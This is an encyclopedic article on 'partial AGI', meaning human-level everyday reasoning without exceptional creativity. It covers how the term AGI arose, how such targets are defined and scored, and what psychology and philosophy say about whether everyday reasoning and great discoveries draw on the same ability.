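# Partial AGI: human-level everyday reasoning without exceptional creativity, and how such a target is defined

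## What a partial AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad mental ability at about the human level, though researchers disagree about how broad and how high that ability must be. A partial AGI covers only a stated part of the human range. Here that part is everyday reasoning. Such a system would think as well as ordinary people do at home and at work, but would lack the creativity behind a new physical theory or a great work of art. Some people call this a "75% AGI", an informal label with no agreed definition.

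### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discusses how new technologies might upset the military balance. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or have any other competence that their work did not require. Gubrud set no upper limit, but most of his examples are jobs that trained, otherwise unremarkable people do every day, so in that respect his definition was already close to partial AGI.

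Gubrud's paper soon sank into obscurity, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2007. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after he had adopted the term.

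The "general" in AGI marked a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs that do one thing, such as filter spam. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Some researchers thought the field had lost sight of its original goal, a broadly capable and humanlike machine. They could make that complaint without saying how clever the machine would be. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explained in September 2026 that breadth is separate from level of ability: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

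People have since defined the missing level in different ways. In 2025 Legg, quoted by Kahn, said that an AGI can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and called this the natural minimum bar. His DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a much higher bar, "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". Legg calls these two levels minimal AGI and full AGI. Minimal AGI covers roughly what an adult does in an ordinary week, while full AGI covers everything humans can do collectively, including Einstein's physics. No single person has ever had that whole range, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that anyone could. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because mental abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and for the same reason are poor long-term planners.

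### Everyday reasoning and two kinds of creativity

Everyday reasoning is the thinking that most adults manage in daily life and ordinary work, including how they handle unfamiliar situations. A good example is the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Besides walking and pouring, the machine has to work out which cupboard is likely to hold the cups, how this coffee maker opens, and what to use instead if the filters have run out.

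That last question already calls for some everyday creativity, the small new ideas that ordinary people have. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, a review of many earlier studies, gives the example of a new dish invented to amaze the family. Exceptional creativity is work that changes a field, such as the general theory of relativity, and very few people ever produce it.

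Psychologists call these two "little-c" and "Big-C" creativity and place them on a continuum. Where Big-C begins is a matter of convention. Almost nobody would qualify if it required influence that lasts for centuries and across nations, so *The Language of Creativity* sets the threshold lower, at work that has international impact now or has started a new field or technology. Winning a Nobel Prize or being elected to the US National Academy of Sciences meets this threshold.

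Psychologists use the term "Pro-c" for the creativity of people who have spent years in a field and need new ideas to do their jobs, such as designers, working scientists, and some managers and teachers. It covers a wide range between everyday creativity, such as that of a home cook, and the creativity behind Nobel Prize-winning work. The phrase "everyday reasoning without exceptional creativity" doesn't specify whether a system needs Pro-c creativity. A system that can improvise a coffee filter but cannot design a decent advertising campaign would fit the phrase, as would one that can do both, although an employer would see a great difference between them.

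The target should include everyday creativity, since people can hardly cope with the unfamiliar without it. Examiners already try to measure it on a large scale. *Generative Constraint*, a paper on music teaching, points out that the OECD built the creative thinking part of its 2022 PISA school tests around everyday, or "little-c", creativity rather than eminent achievement.

### A percentage of what?

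A term like "75% AGI" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies what the percentage measures. It could refer to three quarters of jobs, tasks or mental abilities, to a machine that outperforms three quarters of people, or to a project that is three quarters finished. Some proposals do specify the measure. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, instead uses ten domains of mental ability, with a well-educated adult as the standard.

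Two figures from 2025 show how widely such numbers can differ. In July, a consultant's running tally, *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, stood at 94%. In October, Hendrycks's team gave 57% to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been released in August. The countdown uses the median human as its standard and includes physical skills such as assembling furniture, which should make it the harder test in that respect. But the consultant raises the figure when milestones are reported, while Hendrycks's team adds up results from a fixed set of tests. The two numbers measure different things, so neither corrects the other. Even a well-defined score can be read too loosely. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by a member of Hendrycks's team, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", but the remaining progress may take far longer than the progress so far.

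### Five choices

Defining a partial AGI target means choosing the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, the method for combining results into one score, the test conditions, and the passing score. Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* discusses the tasks, the people and the standard of performance. One of his readers added time and tools as factors to consider.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these decisions. A computer program works as an office assistant, answering letters, booking travel, reconciling accounts and calming angry customers. It does the job well, but in years of service it has never had an important new idea. A tester gives it ten kinds of office and household problems, with 100 of each kind. A typical adult would solve 80 of each kind, and an experienced human assistant would solve 90. The program solves 95 of each kind in nine of them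 but only 40 in the tenth, keeping track of what colleagues agreed some weeks ago, so its average is 89.5.

**Tasks.** On this list the program comfortably beats the typical adult. If we add two kinds of physical work, greasing a car and making coffee in a strange kitchen, the program scores zero on both because it has no hands. Its average drops to just under 75, below the adult's 80. Physical work used to be part of the idea. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease cars. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost this connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter instead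 defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and even a very good office assistant does only a small part of that work.

Adding great discoveries to the test makes no difference as long as the tester compares the program with a typical adult, who has made none either. Exceptional creativity becomes a requirement only when the tester also switches the comparison to exceptionally creative people.

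**Comparison group.** The program fails by half a point against experienced human assistants, who score 90. Todd argues for this sort of comparison because employers usually hire people who specialize in the job rather than people picked at random. That is a good reason when judging whether a machine can replace a worker, but a weaker one when judging whether it has the common sense of an ordinary adult. The program's lack of ideas starts to matter when it is compared with the best person in every field, and it fails that comparison by a wide margin.

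**Scoring rule.** An average can hide one weak result behind nine strong ones. Under a rule that requires the typical adult's level in every kind of task, the program fails because its weak result is 40 and the typical adult's is 80. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a strict rule of this kind in March 2026, under which a system would have to match the median person in each of ten mental faculties. The weak spot matters little in an office where a colleague can look up old agreements, but it may matter a great deal in one that leaves the program in charge for a year.

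**Test conditions.** If the tester allows the program a searchable record of past meetings, its score might rise from 40 to 90. This is not obviously cheating, since human assistants keep notes. Todd's reader pointed out that an expert in mathematics can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software, so "human level" depends on the tools allowed. Time limits have a similar effect, as does help from a person who steps in when the program makes a mistake.

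Requiring several correct answers in a row makes a test much harder. If the program has a 95% chance of solving each problem of some kind, and its errors are independent, it will solve ten in a row only about 60% of the time. An employer who needs every invoice to be right should look at the 60% figure. The typical adult, at 80% per problem, would solve ten in a row about 11% of the time. A tester who requires an unbroken run from the program has to require it from people too, or the difference in standards will determine the result.

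**Cut-off.** The program missed the experienced assistants' average by half a point, so it would pass if a tester accepted 95% of their level, or 85.5. Under the strict scoring rule, its worst result is half the typical adult's, so it would fail a cut-off at 75% of the adult's level in every kind of task and just pass one at 50%. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Todd agrees that any line on a continuous scale is arbitrary, but defends the human level. He argues that below it AI remains a tool that makes people more productive, while above it AI could work independently, more like an addition to the workforce. On that argument, the cut-off should be the point where the machine can work without a person beside it, and a percentage alone can't determine where that is.

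### When a vague destination stops being enough

For a long time hardly anyone needed to make these choices. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination for a driver starting from the other side of the country, because every address in it lies in the same direction. On arrival, the driver has to know whether to head for San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose.

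Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, made much the same argument in a 2026 essay. When the term AGI was new, all AI was so far from meeting any definition of it that a loose term was useful. If abilities had then improved evenly, AI might have met the various definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI is very strong in some abilities and weak in others, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another. Toner concludes that people should drop the term and name the specific milestone they mean, such as AI research that runs without humans. Partial AGI could be such a milestone if whoever uses the phrase has made the five choices. Otherwise the phrase is still vague, though it covers a narrower range of possibilities than AGI does.

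Gubrud and Goertzel, who gave the term AGI its start, now give different answers about whether it has been achieved. Gubrud declared in March 2026 that it had, in a statement quoted in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. That September, as OpenAI was saying that its new model Astra might mean AGI had arrived or was imminent, Goertzel told Musser that Astra made him faster but still lacked a creative spark. Gubrud's 1997 definition did not require one, so if he still holds to it, the two men are not contradicting each other.

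## Whether everyday reasoning and great discoveries draw on the same ability

Nearly every adult can plan a journey, calm a quarrel or free a stuck drawer, and almost none will ever produce a new physical theory. This doesn't show that the two need different abilities. Whether most people lack the ability behind exceptional achievement is disputed, because a person can have an ability and never get the training, time or luck to show it. Even if most people do lack it, it doesn't follow that a machine could reason like an ordinary person without it, since engineers don't have to build machines the way evolution built people.

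### Four levels of creativity

In 2009 the psychologists James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto proposed a model with four levels of creativity. The upper three are everyday (little-c), professional (Pro-c) and field-changing (Big-C) creativity. The lowest, mini-c, covers insights that are new and meaningful to the person who has them. A child who notices that two odd numbers always add up to an even one has had a mini-c idea, although mathematicians have known this for millennia. Beghetto writes in *The 4C Model of Creativity Explained* that mini-c becomes little-c when we share our ideas and other people recognize them.

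The levels in this model depend partly on things outside the creator's head, so it is hard to define a partial AGI as a system that has the lower levels and lacks the top one. A professional actor can make a good living in soap operas without reaching Pro-c, as *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* points out, while many amateurs do reach it. Nobody counts as Big-C without a product that pushes a field in a new direction. If Einstein's early papers had burned before anyone read them, his thinking would have been the same, but those papers would not have made him a Big-C creator. The four levels therefore classify achievements and leave open whether one mental process or several produce them. Kaufman and Beghetto also meant the model to describe how private insights develop into public work, which fits a shared process somewhat better than separate ones.

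### Does intelligence stop mattering at some point?

The threshold hypothesis is psychology's best-known argument that high creativity is distinct from intelligence. It holds that creativity rises with intelligence up to a point, usually put at an IQ of 120, beyond which extra intelligence makes no difference. About one person in eleven scores above 120. If the hypothesis is right, something other than intelligence separates a great physicist from a merely bright person, and a machine might reason very well without it.

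Psychologists usually credit the threshold hypothesis to J. P. Guilford, who studied creativity in the mid-20th century, but Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) show in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that he meant something else. Guilford wrote that a high IQ is not sufficient for high creative ability but is "almost a necessary condition" for it. On a graph of creativity against intelligence, this produces a triangle: people of low intelligence all score low on creativity, while people of high intelligence score anywhere from low to high. A threshold would instead appear as a line that rises and then flattens. Guilford and a colleague found triangles for 20 of 25 tests that used verbal material, but no break in the line, and concluded that there was no threshold.

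A triangular scatter plot of creativity against intelligence is enough to show that some very intelligent people are not creative. A flat line above a certain level of intelligence would also mean that further intelligence adds nothing to creativity. Researchers have spent decades testing this second claim.

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Test, people list unusual uses for an object such as a newspaper within a time limit. Researchers count the ideas or ask judges to rate how original they are. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. The average correlation with intelligence was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence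 therefore accounts for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the differences between people in divergent thinking. The link was stronger, up to 0.37, when researchers ran the task like a test, told people to be creative and scored originality.

An earlier meta-analysis, by Kyung Hee Kim in 2005, looked for the threshold directly. It found correlations of 0.235 below an IQ of 120 and 0.201 above it, too close to count as different. Gerwig and colleagues decided not to repeat the comparison because meta-analysis is poorly suited to it. A meta-analysis uses the average IQ of each sample, and two samples with different averages can still contain many people of the same IQ.

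Studies that use individual scores have found thresholds, but at different IQs. Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children and found that the link between IQ and the number and variety of their ideas weakened above an IQ of about 109. For originality, the threshold was about 117. Jauk and colleagues (2013) found thresholds of about 85, 100 or 120, depending on how they scored the ideas.

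Some of these breaks may be statistical artifacts. Weiss and colleagues point out that many researchers split their sample at an IQ of 120 and compare the correlations on either side. The upper group covers a much narrower range of IQs, which weakens any correlation. If intelligence and creativity followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.25 and no threshold, splitting the population at 120 would give a correlation of about 0.21 in the lower group and 0.10 in the upper one. A researcher could easily mistake that drop for a threshold. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, a 2019 paper, likewise traces such patterns to disturbance in the data.

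To avoid the problem, Weiss and colleagues treated intelligence as a continuous scale. In two samples, of 456 and 438 people, they examined whether the spread of creativity scores changed with intelligence, looked for a bend in the line relating the two, and fitted a series of overlapping models along the range of intelligence. None of the three methods revealed a threshold in either sample, and the team recommended abandoning the threshold idea.

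In the largest recent test, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026), Chiang, Siu and colleagues studied 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment program. They found a correlation of only 0.123 between intelligence and creative potential, and no change in slope at an IQ of 120. A computer search put the best-fitting breakpoint at an IQ of about 102. Below that point, ten extra IQ points went with about one more idea on the Alternate Uses Test, and above it with about a third of an idea. But a line with this bend fitted the data only marginally better than a straight one, and few students were in the lower group because the average IQ was almost 120. The study also counted ideas without judging their quality.

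The threshold moves from 85 to 120 as the scoring changes, so it is weak evidence for a boundary in the mind. Even a firm result would have little bearing on physicists, because thinking of ten uses for a newspaper is very different from thinking of general relativity. Intelligence tests and divergent thinking tests may not even measure different things. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, compared nine models of how the scores might be related, and none fitted well. A brain-imaging study that Gerwig and colleagues discuss found a correlation of 0.63 between the two abilities after allowing for measurement error, and 46% of the brain connections that predicted either ability predicted both.

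### Gifted children, decades later

Real achievements are better evidence than lists of uses for a newspaper, and they give the threshold less support. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* describes research that found a threshold for creative potential but none for creative achievement, which kept rising with intelligence even at fairly high levels.

The most demanding tests come from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. The children took the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17-year-olds, by age 13. At 17, almost all of them would have scored near the maximum, which would have hidden the differences between them. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was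 more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or secured a patent. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, studied 1,586 participants and found that, among those with the same level of degree, people with higher early mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that admission to doctoral programs does not fully explain why high scorers are more likely to produce such work.

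Results for the most gifted children show that ability matters for invention but does not fully explain it. Lubinski and Benbow report on two groups, of 320 and 259 people, who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. In adulthood, 15% of one group and 9% of the other held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. Most people in both groups held none, though some had gone into law, business or the arts, where patents are not the measure of success.

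Their fields tended to match their strengths. In another group, of 563 gifted people, 160 had published scholarly work or obtained a patent by the age of 48. Those who published in the humanities and social sciences tended to have been stronger in verbal than in spatial ability as teenagers, while those with patents tended to have been stronger in spatial ability. Early mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the type of achievement, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. This suggests that creative work draws on several abilities that ordinary tests can measure, and that the mix varies by field. The results show no sign of a separate creative ability, although tests of reasoning could hardly have detected one.

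Across the wider population, intelligence test scores are only weakly linked to creative achievement. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of 0.16. The link was stronger in science than in the arts or everyday creativity. Personality, motivation, practice and opportunity may therefore matter a great deal. According to the review, solving an intelligence test takes minutes, while a creative achievement can take decades, and many highly intelligent people may not want to spend their lives that way.

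None of this research covers the highest level of creativity. A patent or a journal article usually represents professional creativity, and Big-C creators are so rare that ordinary psychological studies include none. The evidence counts against the idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of 120, but it doesn't show whether Einstein's achievements required something that a productive scientist lacks.

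### Great discoveries as ordinary thinking

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in *The Creative Mind* (1990) that creativity of every kind relies on everyday abilities such as noticing, remembering and recognizing analogies. She distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A student who works out a proof without knowing that Euclid had found it has been creative in the personal sense. Whether the idea is also historically new depends on what other people did earlier, which is a question for historians. Boden concluded that psychology has to explain the personal kind, and that no separate mental process sets historical creativity apart.

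Boden did recognize that some new ideas are more radical than others. People can combine familiar ideas or explore an existing style. More rarely, they change the rules of the style, which lets them think things they could not have thought before. Her example was August Kekulé, who proposed in the 1860s that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists were used to thinking of such molecules as open chains. Boden argued that even this change, from an open shape to a closed one, came from a common mental habit rather than a special talent. People often try the opposite of what they have assumed. Kekulé also had a detailed knowledge of chemistry, which allowed him to see that the ring was worth pursuing.

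The psychologist Robert Weisberg came to a similar view by studying how particular discoveries happened. In *Creativity: Beyond the Myth of Genius* (1993) and other books, he argued that creative people use ordinary thinking, extended by unusual knowledge and commitment. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, borrowed the method of building physical models from the chemist Linus Pauling, who had recently used it to find a helix in proteins. They also relied on other people's X-ray data, including Rosalind Franklin's. Their first model of DNA incorrectly had three strands, with the backbone on the inside, and they corrected it step by step as they learned more.

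Weisberg also found evidence against the popular idea that insight comes in a leap once a person drops a false assumption. In the nine-dot puzzle, people must connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The usual explanation for why people fail is that they don't think to draw outside the square. In 1981 Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to go outside the square, and most of them still couldn't solve it. They needed more specific knowledge of how such lines work.

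The obvious weakness of case histories is that they start from people who succeeded. Every step may look ordinary in hindsight, just as every move a chess grandmaster makes is one that a beginner is allowed to make. The difficulty is choosing the right moves again and again. Pauling published a wrong model of DNA in early 1953, shortly before Watson and Crick published the right one. Weisberg can point out that Pauling hadn't seen the best X-ray images. But to show that knowledge and access explain every such difference, someone would also have to study the people who had both and discovered nothing.

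Partial AGI could still be possible if Boden and Weisberg are right that great discoveries need the same kind of thinking as daily life, only more of it. A machine could have enough of that thinking for daily life but too little for great discoveries.

### Deutsch's all-or-nothing ability

The physicist David Deutsch rejects even this possibility. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that the ability to create explanations, accounts of what exists in the world and why it behaves as it does, distinguishes people from other animals and from existing machines. A good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess is mourning for her daughter would work just as well with a different goddess or a different grievance. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted can't be changed so easily, and it also correctly implies that the southern hemisphere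 has summer when the north has winter.

Deutsch thinks that anyone who can create explanations at all can, in principle, create any explanation. He draws an analogy with computers. Early calculating machines each did a few jobs, but a machine with a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A machine can't be partly universal by having only some of those operations. Deutsch calls the change from limited to universal machines a "jump to universality" and believes that human thought made a similar jump.

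He also believes that ordinary learning depends on this ability. A child who sees her father knock before opening a door cannot copy the rule, because she has only seen him knock on one door on one morning. She has to guess whether the custom applies to bedrooms, shops or cupboards, and correct her guess if it is wrong. Even to become conventional, a person has to create ideas about what other people are doing. On this view, a system with everyday reasoning would already have the ability Einstein had, and a system without that ability would only be imitating everyday reasoning.

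Critics of Deutsch's comparison between minds and computers can point out that universality describes what a machine could do with unlimited time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s is universal, but it could not finish a modern weather forecast in time to be useful. Two minds could likewise have the same ability in principle, but one might need ten thousand years to discover relativity. On Deutsch's own account, ordinary adults have the universal ability but no exceptional achievements, and a machine could be in the same position. His argument therefore rules out a machine with only part of the ability, but still allows one that has all of it and achieves modest results.

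The studies of gifted children don't refute Deutsch either. By 13, a child has had years to acquire ideas, interests and study habits, so a high SAT score may reflect these as well as any inborn capacity. His weaker point is his assumption that everyday reasoning consistently requires new explanations. People get through much of an ordinary day on habit and memory, and nobody has measured how much of the day requires anything more.

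### How children get the idea of a chair

In 2025, two researchers on AI risk, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, applied the same question to AI while debating whether very powerful AI was likely within a few years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen said that a person can either take an idea from someone else or get it "originarily", as its source. As with Boden's personal creativity, an originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world, because people can reinvent things independently.

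Benson-Tilsen says that small children develop the concept of a chair largely on their own, from seeing, climbing on and falling off chairs, rather than by copying it from adults. They attach the word to it afterwards. He thinks that nearly all children learn most things in this way and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do not. For him, whether AGI is coming is a question about this ability. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, describes AGI as something that affects the world by figuring out how to figure things out, which is close to the view of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

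One reader of the debate objected that the intelligence needed to expand human knowledge is extremely rare, and that society might have to raise a billion people to get one scientist who noticeably advances a particular field. Benson-Tilsen replied that all children, apart from extreme cases, have this type of intelligence. On this view, they use roughly the same mechanism as people who expand human knowledge, but don't do so themselves because earlier generations have already made the easy discoveries.

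Some observations of children support him. English-speaking children say "goed" and "mouses", forms they rarely hear from adults, so they must have worked out a rule for themselves. But in 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network on English verbs, and it made similar mistakes with the past tense. Other researchers disputed how closely the network resembled a child, but the experiment does show that such mistakes alone can't prove that children have an ability machines lack.

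One of Demski's replies was that language models were already slightly creative. He cited an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function without showing it the function itself. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which Demski took as a small example of forming an idea from evidence. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to an idea it already had, like someone who already has the concept of a chair and learns the word for it.

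The two also disagreed about how creativity could appear in training data. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that mathematicians publish finished proofs and almost never record the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them, so a model trained on their papers gets little data about the process of discovery. Demski replied that models also learn by trying to solve problems and keeping the reasoning that works. He expected that a model would eventually have to invent new concepts to get better at proving theorems.

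Demski replied that a machine might not need much creativity. He used the idea of the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know, which he borrowed from an audience member at an earlier live debate. Each person knows only a tiny part of what humanity knows, so there may be many conclusions that no one has drawn because no one has put the relevant facts together. A machine that had read everything could find them. Demski added an "inductive closure", which would also include the patterns one could infer from existing evidence, then everything that follows from those patterns, and so on. He thought such a machine would surpass human experts at questions that call for expertise, even without the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen had in mind.

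This would be something like a partial AGI, although an extremely powerful one. But another reader pointed out that the deductive closure of the basic axioms of mathematics already contains every proof that mathematicians will ever find. Demski agreed that he should have limited the amount of computation. That correction weakens the distinction he was trying to make. A machine with unlimited computation could find any proof by trying all possible ones in order, but a machine with a realistic amount needs a good sense of which few paths to try. For hard problems, that sense may be what people mean by creativity.

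Demski also worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do. On a very literal definition, he noted, even a calculator is creative when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Everyone rejects that definition, but it isn't obvious where to draw the line instead. Benson-Tilsen partly addressed this worry by making specific predictions. He expected that for the next few years language models would probably not come up with many concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as their own, do insightful science independently, or match existing models after training on 300 times less data. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. He told a reader that this had changed his mind very little, because proving a new result is a broader category than inventing a concept that other mathematicians want to use.

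By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would begin rapidly improving itself before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. The two still disagreed about whether Treutlein's experiment had shown any creativity, and Demski suspected they differed more over what "creative" meant than over how to read the paper.

### What carries over to machines

Studies of people can't show which abilities a machine could have separately, because people have these abilities together. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, whereas every human grandmaster can also hold a conversation and find their way around a house. A psychologist who had studied only human grandmasters might have concluded that chess at that level requires general intelligence. The correlations between intelligence and patents have the same limitation, because they describe people, whose brains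 share a common design and develop through similar childhoods.

Arguments about what a task requires are different, since they apply to anything that performs the task. Deutsch and Benson-Tilsen believe that ordinary life constantly demands new ideas, which suggests that a machine that copes with ordinary life must be able to produce them. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a machine with an enormous memory may be able to look up what a person with a modest memory has to improvise. For example, using a paper towel as a coffee filter is a small invention for someone who has never heard of it, but many people have written about the trick, so it may be in a language model's training data.

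Benson-Tilsen says that people were right to be impressed by what language models could do, but should also have concluded that these tasks need less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. This is an argument for separability, at least in performance. A machine could do much of what ordinary people do without learning as a child learns. He would expect it to fail where the situation requires a concept that isn't in its training data. A new employee, for instance, has to work out how decisions get made in an office where nobody has written this down. A machine might manage this by comparing the office with thousands of others it has read about, but that would have to be tested.

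The answer also affects how long a partial AGI would remain partial. If it had as much of the ability behind great discoveries as an ordinary person, its owner could run a million copies for years, and a few might find something exceptional, much as a few people do. If it lacked the ability, more copies would mostly produce more work of the same kind. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the second possibility with a laptop that writes and runs a random program every five minutes. The laptop would eventually create an AGI, he says, but that tells us almost nothing about when to expect one.

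## Which people the machine must match

Shane Legg's definitions of minimal AGI and full AGI both cover every kind of mental work. They differ mainly in which people the machine must match. Minimal AGI must match typical people, while full AGI must also match the great physicists and composers. The choice of people can therefore determine whether a definition requires exceptional creativity, even if the definition never mentions creativity.

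### Typical people

Legg explained the two levels to the mathematician Hannah Fry in a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He set the minimal bar at what people can typically do because a machine below it would still fail at things we expect of people. He rejected a much higher bar because many people would fail to meet it, although we believe that people have general intelligence. He also described minimal AGI as the point where an AI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person.

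Legg keeps full AGI separate partly because he isn't sure that building a machine with typical human abilities would lead to it. He said that building such a machine wouldn't necessarily mean that we knew all the "recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary abilities. His scale therefore works whether or not great discoveries draw on the same ability as everyday reasoning.

The word "typical" is ambiguous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a 2023 post in which Legg asked for "better than typical human performance" on nearly every mental task that people can typically do. The word describes both the tasks and the standard for each one. If that standard is the median, half of all people fall below it, far more than Legg seems to have meant to exclude.

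### Hardly anyone is average at everything

Suppose a test measures ten mental abilities and sets the passing score for each at the median. If the abilities were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would pass all ten, the same odds as tossing ten heads in a row.

In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share of people who clear all ten bars rises to 1 in 11.

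This follows from treating each score as the sum of two equally weighted parts, one shared by all ten tests and one specific to each test. Both parts average zero, so a person reaches the median on a test when the specific part is at least as large as the shared part with its sign reversed. That reversed number is a random draw from the same bell curve as the ten specific parts. The person reaches all ten medians when it is the lowest of the eleven draws, which has a one in eleven chance because each draw is equally likely to be the lowest.

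By the same reasoning, a person is equally likely to clear any number of bars from zero to ten. If the rule allowed one miss, 2 people in 11 would therefore pass. If the correlations were 0.3, only about 1 person in 27 would clear all ten.

So a machine that is merely "average at everything" would pass a test that ten people in eleven would fail, whereas Legg wanted a standard that most people could meet. A lower standard would suit his purpose better. If nine people in ten can reach the required level on each ability, about 60% reach it on all ten when the correlations are 0.5, and about 35% when the abilities are unrelated. The lower standard also fits his remark about surprising failures, since it isn't surprising when a person can't do something that half the population can't do either.

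At the other extreme, a machine as good as any human at anything would have no human equal.

### Skilled people

Legg also co-wrote the best-known attempt to sort AI systems by level, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI". It reviews nine earlier definitions and notes that Legg's leaves two questions open: "what tasks?" and "which people?" Its answer to the second is adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, would compare the machine only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

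The table separates how well a system does a task (performance) from how wide a range of tasks it can do that well (generality). Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
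| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists but does nothing else, so it is at the highest level for narrow systems. In 2023, ChatGPT could attempt almost anything and was Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but it did most tasks only at the Emerging level. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to specify the share of tasks required, but they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%,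 because individual people are also better at some tasks than others.

Comparing the machine with skilled people rather than with all adults makes little difference for everyday reasoning, because almost every adult can follow a conversation or plan a shopping trip. It matters much more for specialist work. Most British adults can't read Swedish, so a machine relying on a phrasebook would translate a Swedish contract better than the median British adult. Matching the median professional translator would be much harder.

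The phrase "everyday reasoning without exceptional creativity" leaves open whether the machine needs professional creativity. If it must match skilled people and the tasks include design and research, it needs some, because it must then match the median advertising designer or research chemist.

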